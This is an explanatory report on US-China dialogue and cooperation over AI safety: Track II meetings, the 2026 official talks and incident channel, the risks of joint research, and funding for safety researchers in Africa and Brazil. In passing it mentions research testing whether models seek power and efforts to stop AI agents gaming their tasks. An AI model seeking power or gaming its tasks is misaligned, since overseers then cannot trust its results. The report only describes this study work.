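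Founders Pledge advises funders to make sure that organisers have a plan for briefing officials, and it does not recommend funding dialogues with no connection to policymaking. It describes seven overlapping ways a dialogue might reduce the risk of catastrophe. The charity has funded several dialogues, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but it admits that it has only partly validated these theories and often gives the objections itself.

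Unofficial talks can help correct false fears by giving each side another source of information. Such fears drive what political scientists call the security dilemma. When an insecure state strengthens its defences, its rival cannot tell that the purpose is defensive, assumes the worst and responds in kind. This seems to confirm the first state's fears, and both end up less safe although neither meant to attack. Such misunderstandings are likely with AI because satellites can photograph a missile base but cannot show what a piece of software can do.

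After the United States renounced biological weapons under President Nixon, Soviet officials believed that American work on offensive weapons had continued in secret, according to Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this.

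Perhaps it would have, but the example shows only how much damage mistrust can do. A Soviet official who thought a presidential announcement was a trick could have thought the same of reassurances from visiting scientists. Matthew Evangelista's history of the Pugwash Conferences gives better evidence. He found that Soviet moderates knew so little about their own side's forces that they relied on foreign contacts for basic figures, and that these contacts later helped them win arguments under Gorbachev.

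Participants in unofficial dialogues can learn from them even when what they are told is untrue. They can notice which scientists the Chinese delegation treats with respect, who speaks first, and which institutes sent people. If an eminent safety researcher speaks and her own colleagues ignore her, the Americans learn something that would not appear in a joint statement.

Many organisers also claim that personal contact reduces prejudice. A 2006 review found that people with more contact tended to be somewhat less prejudiced (an average correlation of −0.215). But much of this research concerns settings such as student accommodation. Founders Pledge does not rely on it, because states may have real conflicts of interest that a friendlier delegate cannot remove.

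The Founders Pledge author considers the strongest of the theories to be that dialogues get leaders to pay attention. Donors who want a government to take a risk seriously usually have to fund research, articles and meetings in a capital where many groups compete for attention, and hope that somebody important notices. A dialogue puts the issue directly to elder statesmen and famous scientists from two countries at once. In China it may be one of the few ways to reach leaders, because foreign donors cannot easily fund policy groups there. A delegation can also shame its counterparts into doing some work. If the Americans keep bringing long reports on AI misuse, for example, the Chinese may commission their own.

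Although the Soviet political system was closed, Evangelista found that its centralisation sometimes made it easier to influence, because a reformer who persuaded the general secretary could overcome the generals' objections. China has a similar structure, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power further, but Founders Pledge calls it a major uncertainty whether the comparison holds. It should also worry a donor that the Soviet successes depended so much on Gorbachev, because reformers in such a system have nobody else to turn to if they fail to persuade the leader.

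Outside experts can spend months on a technical problem that officials have no time for. The charity calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". Its main example is the negotiation of the 1963 ban on most kinds of nuclear tests. The Soviet side objected to foreign inspectors on its territory, so scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed seismic instruments, or "black boxes", that could detect tests without inspectors. Two senior American officials credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

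The final treaty did not use the boxes and did not cover underground tests. The proposal may have kept the negotiations moving, but it did not solve the problem the scientists had designed it to solve. More than twenty years later, the Natural Resources Defense Council was still trying to show that seismometers could be installed on Soviet soil.

Unofficial dialogues can help prepare official talks. An official can ask a participant to suggest an idea informally and see how the other side reacts. If the reaction is bad, no government has embarrassed itself. Founders Pledge cites unofficial meetings that preceded the Oslo Accords between Israelis and Palestinians and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It warns that organisers like to take credit for successes, which makes such accounts hard to evaluate.

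There is also a little statistical evidence. In a study of conflict mediation, Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it. But unofficial mediators may choose conflicts where peace already looks possible, and Founders Pledge calls the evidence weak for this sort of reason. Böhmelt's cases were also conflicts that needed a mediator, which are quite different from two governments discussing AI.

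Dialogues may help train future officials. Few people understand both AI and China, and governments are short of them. Participants may later join a government and bring their knowledge and contacts with them. This is plausible, and people clearly move from government into the dialogues, since former officials fill the American delegations. But it is hard to show that a dialogue made anyone a better official.

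If a new president has no interest in talks that his predecessor started, an unofficial dialogue can continue and give the next administration somewhere to begin. The charity Founders Pledge gives the example of Henry Kissinger, who attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s and heard from a well-connected Czech in 1967 that Moscow feared an American understanding with China. Two years later he was national security adviser, and he went on to pursue such an understanding. Founders Pledge does not claim that Pugwash caused the policy, because Kissinger might easily have thought of it himself.

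The Brookings dialogue is a better test of whether unofficial talks can survive changes of administration. It began in Donald Trump's first term, continued under Joe Biden and was still meeting after Trump returned to office. But its survival alone did not keep the governments talking. They held official talks on AI once under Biden, then not again until 2026.

Unofficial dialogues can carry messages between governments in a crisis. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through unofficial dialogues with American institutions. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts. General Mark Milley reportedly assured a Chinese general that no surprise attack was coming.

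This is the most direct evidence in the US-China case because it follows one message from a dialogue to a decision. But it rests on a single anonymous witness, the Chinese had other ways to warn Washington, and none of the dialogues in the story is identified as being about AI. Still, the telephone call is worth considering for a donor who wants to know what $200,000 might buy.

### The official talks return

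In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and announced that their governments would resume official talks on AI. Hass pointed out to Brookings that the leaders already knew they would meet again in September, which in effect gave their officials a deadline. He advised both sides to agree on an agenda before the talks, and thought cyberattacks on essential services were the most promising subject.

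The talks began as part of trade negotiations. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese teams had discussed AI during economic consultations. Three days later, Trump received Xi in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

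The two sides did not quite agree on what to call the subject. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting it.

Accounts also differ on whether the dialogue had started. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) ("China-US AI dialogue begins") counts the September talks, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as the first round. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, the spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge and did not say that it had already happened.

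The two governments set the next round for 27 November. United Daily News reported that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participant list. Hass had wanted this kind of preparation after Geneva, but officials could have seen the need for it on their own.

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of them. Comparing methods could involve more than the coordination the London scientists had asked for, but how much more depends on whether the testers share unpublished work.

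### What the incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, and it needs a lot of technical work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described some of that work in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The channel would also need staff with technical training.

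Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

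Each proposal leaves a difficult decision open. Reporting every break-in will flood the channel, but waiting until a hospital has closed may be too late to help. Reporting an accident also reveals something about the system that caused it, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

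### An agreement nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" an AI system makes, while in the other, a human must be involved before a "major military operation" begins.

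Under the first version, a person would have to take part even when software proposes a new route for a supply lorry, while under the second, an AI system might be free to choose individual targets once a person had approved the operation. The written statements from the summit don't show which version is correct, because none mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account quotes Xi only as saying that AI should always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

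TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it was much easier to understand.

### Do official talks make the unofficial ones unnecessary?

The Shenzhen agreement still needs definitions of which operations are "major" and how much a human must do to count as "involved", since even a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved. The unofficial experts from Brookings and Tsinghua have already discussed what "autonomy" means, so they are well placed to suggest definitions that both governments could accept.

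Officials will probably need such help. Edelman told Brookings that people in government don't have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, and rely on outsiders for them. It is uncertain whether this government will use their work. The treasury secretary leads the American side of the talks, which grew out of trade negotiations, so think tanks whose contacts used to work on security policy may need to find new ones.

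The link to trade also makes the official talks vulnerable in a way that the unofficial ones are not. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the economic negotiations collapse, the AI talks could easily collapse too, and an unofficial channel would then be useful in the way Founders Pledge describes.

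American politics adds to the uncertainty. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this has reduced Trump's ability to deliver what he promises. The argument about surviving elections was about this kind of change.

Official and unofficial talks can get in each other's way. In the nuclear case, Chinese officials answered requests for official talks by saying that the unofficial ones were going well. Now official talks could hamper unofficial ones. With negotiations under way, either government might tell its experts to say nothing that would weaken its position, which would make the unofficial meetings dull. American participants could also be accused of undercutting their own negotiators. Founders Pledge recommends keeping governments informed, which should reduce the risk of that accusation but may make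 governments more likely to restrict what their experts say.

Beijing has not closed the other channels so far. On 13 November, while officials were preparing the next round, Foreign Minister Wang Yi received Americans who had come for a dialogue between the two countries' political parties. He urged more dialogue and cooperation on AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The party dialogue has met 15 times and is not mainly about AI, but Wang presumably still sees some value in unofficial visitors, since he met with them.

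### Spies in the room

Wang's hospitality could also mean that Beijing welcomes unofficial visitors because they are useful to it. One person Founders Pledge interviewed said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. During the Cold War, the Soviet and East German secret services went further, funding Western peace groups and placing agents in them.

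Organisers do not really deny that the Chinese side collects information. The former official in the INHR talks told a reporter he was sure that someone at every meeting was there to do so. He said he did not mind, because he wanted the Chinese government to hear the Americans' views and an intelligence report would deliver them faster.

This is a good answer as long as the Americans share only what they want Beijing to know. It is weaker if a researcher has a few drinks and explains how her company's unreleased model works. Several organisations place great value on such informal drinks, but conditions that encourage Chinese participants to speak frankly will also encourage Americans to do so. Founders Pledge's remedy is to warn participants in advance and declare some topics off limits. A dialogue among former diplomats is probably less risky in this respect than one among working engineers,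 because the diplomats know fewer technical secrets.

False information is harder to deal with. If Chinese participants exaggerated their country's progress in military AI, the Americans might recommend a faster programme of their own, and the dialogue would have sped up the race it was meant to slow. Founders Pledge advises organisers to ask for evidence, and to tell officials when a claim came without any. Organisers could also compare what Chinese participants say in different dialogues. But the charity concedes that the organisers of different dialogues coordinate very little, so at present nobody is well placed to notice if the same misleading claim appears in several of them.

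### Nobody elected them

Another complaint is that private people, paid by rich donors, should not conduct foreign policy. A US law, the Logan Act of 1799, addresses a version of this concern by making certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Founders Pledge tells organisers to be very clear that they do not represent anyone.

Edelman replies in Brookings that the participants explore ideas and don't make policy. Governments can take up some of these ideas or none. He compares the dialogue to a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity that he used to take part in. The comparison is imperfect because governments choose the members of such groups, while the organisers of a private dialogue choose its participants.

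Governments still make the decisions, so the complaint about private funding of unofficial US-China AI dialogues has more force when it concerns the agenda. Founders Pledge likes these dialogues partly because they bypass the crowded field of ordinary policy advocacy and reach people whom leaders listen to. That is attractive if the donor has chosen an important risk and the right experts, but to someone who disagrees with the donor, it looks like buying a hearing that other people have to argue for.

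The charity recognises part of this problem. It warns that a dialogue can raise one group of experts above the rest of their field, and says some dialogues lean slightly left. It recommends inviting more conservatives and funding a range of views. Both would help, but donors would still decide how wide that range is.

Organisers could address more of the complaint by publishing each meeting's funders, attendees and agenda. To speak freely, participants need to know that nobody will quote them by name, but organisers can promise that and still name the donor.

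## Joint safety research between Western and Chinese scientists

Scientists in the United States and China work together on AI more than scientists in any other pair of countries, and some of their joint papers are about safety. Bucknall and colleagues counted these papers using a public database from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output by country. For each year, they calculated the share of AI safety papers with an American author that also had an author in each other country. China has had the largest share since 2017.

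The data end in 2022 because those for the next two years were incomplete, so they predate both the scientists' dialogues and the newer American restrictions on Chinese partners. Collaboration may have shrunk since then or grown along with the field.

The method also counts a paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain once for China and once for Britain, so the national shares overlap. It classifies authors by where they work, so a Chinese citizen at Berkeley counts as American. A shared byline can mean a long experiment in two laboratories, or a former student who moved home to Beijing and kept writing with her old supervisor. The figures are good evidence that scientists in the two countries can work together, but weak evidence of how many experiments they run jointly.

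Chinese scientists also do much safety research on their own. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, counts almost 90 Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced models over about six months to May 2024. Eleven groups wrote a substantial share of them. Some researchers tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and others tested whether models seek power. Concordia AI also thought the papers had become much better and more relevant, though it promotes the field and may have judged them generously.

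Public bodies pay for some Chinese safety research. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, at least three government-backed institutes had published safety tests for advanced models by the end of 2024. The Shanghai and Beijing governments each set up a safety laboratory that year, although no further details of the Shanghai laboratory's work had emerged. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI was covering ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from gaming their tasks. Western laboratories now have more potential partners in China, though these partners need less Western help.

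### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues thought that official guidance on foreign partners did not address what is distinctive about AI safety research, and they identified four risks that depend on a project's subject.

One risk of joint safety research is that it makes AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This improves the model's behavior but can also make it more capable. A government that wants such gains for itself will not want its scientists to share them. If the gains are dangerous enough, the project may be a bad idea even without a foreign partner.

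A joint project can also help one side more than the other. The leading country has the most to lose, because its rival may learn things the leader already knows. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities try to get the best performance out of it, and developers can use the same techniques. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in.

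The remaining risks have less to do with AI's general abilities. Research can expose other secrets. For example, scientists may need to know where a country's computer networks are weak to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to them. A partner might also cause harm on purpose by hiding a back door in shared software or using borrowed computers for something other than the research.

Bucknall and colleagues do not claim their list is complete. They also leave the benefits of particular projects for others to study, so their framework can help identify safer projects but not more useful ones. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, and Chinese scientists might have rated the risks differently or added others.

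### Verification, risk by risk

Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as a developer's claim to have trained a particular model on a particular dataset. An evaluator might instead try to discover what data the developer used.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any single AI model, and asked a joint team to design a way to check compliance.

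The team's work would probably not advance AI in general, because measuring how much computing a training run used does not improve the model. Some other kinds of verification are more likely to do so. For example, formal verification, which means trying to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties that the developers did not know about.

Joint research would not help one side much more than the other if both agreed beforehand on what to measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew roughly what the other would see.

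The risk of exposing secrets is a bigger problem. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice the security system, and a team that builds a monitoring device into a chip may need to know a lot about the chip. Some engineers are working on devices that don't depend on the details of the hardware, which would reduce this risk.

A dishonest partner could also build a flaw into the method and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes. This should make such a flaw harder to hide, though how much harder would depend on the method.

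They rated verification and three other areas of research against the same four risks:

| Area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
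| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Infrastructure, such as software for running tests or a computing cluster for scientists from several countries, scores worse because it has so many uses. Evaluations score worse partly because testing for biological or cyber weapons involves secrets.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments and differ only slightly, with no area scoring above "moderate" for anything. Experiments within an area may well vary more than the areas do. Among evaluations, for example, a joint test of whether a model makes false statements reveals very little, but a joint test of whether it can help design a pathogen could reveal a lot. A funder should probably pay more attention to the particular experiment than to its area's ratings.

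### Writing things down together

Protocols, meaning written rules and good practice, are the safest area for joint work. Scientists from rival countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to judge a company's safety plan, or how to protect a model from theft without revealing anyone's actual defences. The risks are low because the participants mostly write down what they all already know, but that also means the work is barely research.

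Setting standards can also become political. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has used this to justify imposing on foreign companies some standards that Chinese organisations had promoted. They regard such misuse as exceptional and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

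Western and Chinese scientists also write joint reviews of the science, which Bucknall and colleagues put in the same area. A British government department led a review of the risks of advanced AI, with contributions from 30 countries including the United States and China. An interim version came out in May 2024. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were the lead writers of *Singapore Consensus 2026*. Its 14-member steering committee included five people from Chinese organisations, among them Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, along with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and an official from Singapore's technology regulator. Singapore's AI safety institute published it, which put a third government's name on work that Washington and Beijing might have found awkward to sponsor together.

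In March 2026, Zhou chaired the first meeting of a new Chinese standards group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. The Safe AI Forum also works on this subject. Each country could run its own tests without handing over its models, but they would first have to agree on what makes a good test.

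### Where official worries overlap

Another way to choose a subject is to find out what both countries already worry about. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of this paper and the one on risks.

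Researchers who could read both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or remedy they discussed. Two of them then separately judged whether agreement on each topic was strong, moderate or weak, and resolved their differences by discussion. The researchers did not calculate how consistently different people applied the labels, so another team might have labelled some passages differently.

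They found strong agreement that AI systems should be reliable and that users should know how the systems reach their results. Both countries also favoured using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, academics and officials together. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and most kinds of testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

The topic of dangerous capabilities, the main subject of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, received a moderate rating. Documents from both countries mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but they tended to treat the danger differently. A Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, along with gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know whether an AI system made a weapon easier to build than the internet already did. A model that refuses to provide a recipe but helps a user work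 out why an experiment went wrong might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one. Two teams would have to settle this difference before they could run a test together.

The comparison is out of date. The documents are from April 2024 or earlier, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Donald Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues found much less Chinese than American concern about loss of human control, but in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to that risk and to biological risks.

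The two papers seem to disagree about testing. Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, while Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations are a relatively difficult area for cooperation. Shared worries are a good reason for the governments to talk, but a much weaker reason to give a rival access to their laboratories. Both papers can be right if the governments agree on which abilities to test for and what result should cause alarm, but run the tests separately.

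Siddiqui and colleagues suggest other venues for less sensitive subjects. Standards bodies could discuss reliability, and an industry group that works on labelling AI-generated content could invite Chinese companies. Participants in unofficial dialogues could compare how each country registers its most powerful models.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that the two countries need to agree on much (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that each country should make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel".

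Sheehan thinks contact can still help each side learn methods from the other and find out how seriously the other takes the problem. Americans have more experience with technical research on advanced models, while Chinese officials have spent four years running a system of compulsory registration and testing. He does not want the United States to copy that system, which also serves censorship, but he thinks Americans could learn from how it works.

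The second use does not require trust. Even if the Americans don't believe Chinese officials who say they are testing for some danger, a few hours of detailed questions will often show whether the officials have thought hard about it. If neither side knows anything about the other's precautions, both will probably assume there are none.

Sheehan's argument complicates the choice of what to research jointly. Verification is one of the safest subjects for rivals to study together, but without binding agreements there is little to verify. Sheehan would most like the two sides to discuss testing for dangerous capabilities, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as riskier.

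Verification research is still worth starting early, because methods for checking how computing hardware is used are immature and formal proofs don't yet work for language models. Governments that waited for a treaty before funding this research might find they had no way to enforce the treaty. The American seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 were also working on ways to verify a nuclear test ban that their own government did not want.

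### Helping a rival build better AI

The main objection to joint safety research is that making AI safer often makes it better. An army has little use for a system that ignores orders, so a method that makes models obey could remove an obstacle to a rival's military use of AI. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, calls China's advanced systems a serious and growing threat to US national security and finds that at least seven Chinese developers have formidable systems. A reader who accepts this may reasonably ask why American scientists should help make those systems more dependable.

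Sheehan replies that it depends on how much the technique improves safety compared with capability. If it made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he would probably want even an adversary to use it. The principle is sensible, and the United States followed it when it shared designs for nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union. But the figures are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure safety as a percentage. Someone would still have to estimate the balance before sharing the technique. If the details seemed too risky to share, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead. He also points out that the next important safety method may come from China.

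Bucknall and colleagues propose avoiding much of the problem by choosing subjects with small side effects. That works for counting chips but excludes some of the most useful safety research, including work on training models to behave well.

The objection that collaboration passes knowledge to China is weaker for work that scientists intend to publish. A Chinese developer can read an American paper whether or not it has a Chinese co-author, so refusing to collaborate withholds little beyond the researchers' discussions. The objection is stronger for unpublished methods, though export-control law may already prevent researchers from sharing those.

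*Red Lines* also says that the Chinese developers release their systems with open weights. American officials may see this as part of the threat, but it also gives Americans a reason to want Chinese developers to know how to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model before release, since terrorists anywhere could use a model that still had it.

Some critics are more concerned about Beijing's motives than about the technical side effects. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects that Beijing will not negotiate about safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure through export controls. Sheehan also would not relax the controls in exchange for promises on safety, because he thinks a government that makes AI safer only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This is also a problem for McGuire's approach, since pressure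 may extract a promise without any real effort to keep it.

The growth of Chinese safety research suggests that at least some of the interest is genuine, since nobody in Washington was funding it. It doesn't show that Chinese companies would accept delays for safety. The objection is a good reason to turn down some projects, particularly those that would reveal unpublished ways of getting more capability out of a model, but not a joint paper on how to count chips.

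### Who pays for the research

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, funds doctoral students who study US-China relations in AI. Its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* cover five years of tuition and fees and provide $10,000 for research expenses, plus a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities. If the stipend also lasts five years, it comes to $200,000 per student, as much as the grant that revived the nuclear talks with China.

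The institute names five fellows, at King's College London, Johns Hopkins, Cambridge, Oxford and the University of Southern Denmark. One of them, Kristy Loke, co-wrote the paper on promising topics for dialogue. The fellowship pays for research about cooperation, such as what would make it work and which institutions might support it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* describes one such project, a dissertation on how countries seek status and legitimacy through AI, which a student could complete without working with a Chinese scientist.

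Private money that openly supports US-China work on AI safety seems to pay mainly for meetings, and to a lesser extent for people who study the relationship. Grants for contact with China from Jaan Tallinn, the Packard Foundation and Founders Pledge went mostly to meetings and the organisations that run them. None funded a joint experiment by a Chinese and a Western laboratory.

Scientists in the two countries still write papers together, and most of the money for that work probably comes from ordinary university salaries and general research grants, with no mention of cooperation with China. Even the paper by Bucknall and colleagues had some public support of this kind, since one of its authors acknowledges a fellowship from the British research funder UKRI.

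Donors have several likely reasons to prefer meetings to joint experiments. A dialogue is fairly cheap and may produce a signed statement within days, while an experiment may need years of staff time and a lot of computing power. An experiment is also more likely to be hindered by the Chinese law on foreign non-profits and by American universities' worries about their federal grants. Donors may also think that ordinary academic funding will cover publishable research, and that their own money makes more difference where nobody else will pay.

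Governments pay for safety research at home but have created few channels for joint projects. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of safety research. But according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, China was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to those institutes. The association gives foreign governments a body to approach, but not a shared budget.

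In the US, even NSF's proposed ban would let the agency fund a joint project with Tsinghua. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that fragmented bureaucracies can also prevent cooperation even when leaders want it, because cooperation needs agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. A jointly funded experiment would similarly need an office in each capital that could approve both the science and the security precautions.

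The Future of Life Institute accepted no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for resuming them. The current fellows presumably keep their funding, but fewer students will follow them. The pause should hardly affect joint papers by established scientists, which never depended on the fellowship. A university would do much more damage to that work by telling its staff to avoid Chinese partners.

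## Support for AI safety researchers in the Global South

Private donors who fund AI work in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia) mostly pay to train people who might study the dangers of advanced AI. Government funding mostly helps these countries use AI and write rules for it, although Britain and Canada also announced a safety centre in Cape Town in 2025.

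### Ten fellows in Cape Town

From January to April 2026, the non-profit AI Safety South Africa ran a research fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work with people and with one another without causing harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this field, oversaw the research and paid part of the cost.

*Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers' Manifund appeal for donors, gives a budget of about $20,500 for each fellow. Nearly half of this was the stipend, advertised at $3,000 a month in *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. When they published the appeal, the organisers had a $30,000 grant from a private fund and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the foundation, which would pay for six fellows. They wanted 12 to 15 because fellows get much of their support from one another.

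The organisers of Africa's first Cooperative AI fellowship took ten fellows after the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed and a company donated computing time. About one applicant in 100 got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so the programme was only partly for Africans. The organisers had advertised its location, Cape Town, as cheaper than the field's British and American centres.

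Researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere mentored the fellows, and research managers helped them with their projects and careers. Two fellows built a tool to explore whether AI agents can draw out people's opinions and represent them faithfully in a debate with other agents. Another wrote a test of whether an agent can identify when it may share private information. The fellows presented their work to more than 80 guests at the University of Cape Town. The foundation published its account in June, too soon to know whether the fellows would stay in the field.

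Private money paid for the fellowship, but AI Safety South Africa, the small non-profit behind it, also has a government funder. It had received $117,000 for general costs from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest private donor, and had recently won a larger sum, $134,000, from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on how to test AI models.

### A week at Condor Camp

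Condor began with camps for Brazilian university students. Its main known donor is again Open Philanthropy, which gave $301,197 in June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2023) and later another $652,465 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2024). In November 2024 Condor held a camp in South Africa, where it worked with a local AI safety group.

Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp* describes a seven-day programme of lectures, exercises, career workshops and project planning for 24 participants. The organisers looked for talented students who were curious about AI safety but new to it. Condor reported spending $61,004, though the items in its breakdown add up to about $66,400. Either way, the camp cost less than $2,800 per participant.

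Eight participants applied for entry-level positions afterward. All passed the first screening, and two reached later stages. Six founded AI safety groups at two South African universities, and two worked on evaluations for the British institute through the local group.

Condor also asked participants, before and after the camp, what kept them from entering the field. The number who cited a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, but the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. Perhaps they had learned how few paid positions there were. Condor had planned to spend $8,000 on grants for participants' projects after the camp, but its spending breakdown lists none.

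The Brazilian camps have a longer record. Condor surveyed one group after six months and another after twelve, and 70% replied. It reports that 4% of its alumni held positions in AI safety, 23% had done some research and 25% were building local groups. At the latest camp, 82% thought they would probably not have achieved similar results without it. These figures probably overstate the camps' effect, since people who gained little are less likely to answer a survey, and people cannot easily judge what they would otherwise have done. The 4% figure is the most informative, because it measures positions rather than opinions. It is low, but the participants were students, and a year is a short time to start a career.

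### Smaller groups in East Africa

The ILINA Program in Kenya helps Africans enter research on how AI might cause a global catastrophe. It wants to pay each junior research fellow a $12,000 stipend, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, and to cover conference travel. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists a shortfall of $79,950, which would cover six stipends and about $8,000 of travel. ILINA says its alumni have joined top fellowships and leading organisations but gives no numbers, so its results are hard to compare with Condor's.

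AI Safety East Africa relies on volunteers. It has taught learners from seven countries but had too few teachers to accept everyone who applied, according to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. The group warns that it may become inactive without funding.

Losing a donor would therefore affect these programmes differently. The Cape Town fellowship had at least three private funders and could run a smaller cohort if one left. Condor has received about $954,000 from a single donor and would struggle to replace that donor. AI Safety East Africa has hardly any costs to cut, but its volunteers would lose patience.

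### What Britain and Canada pay for

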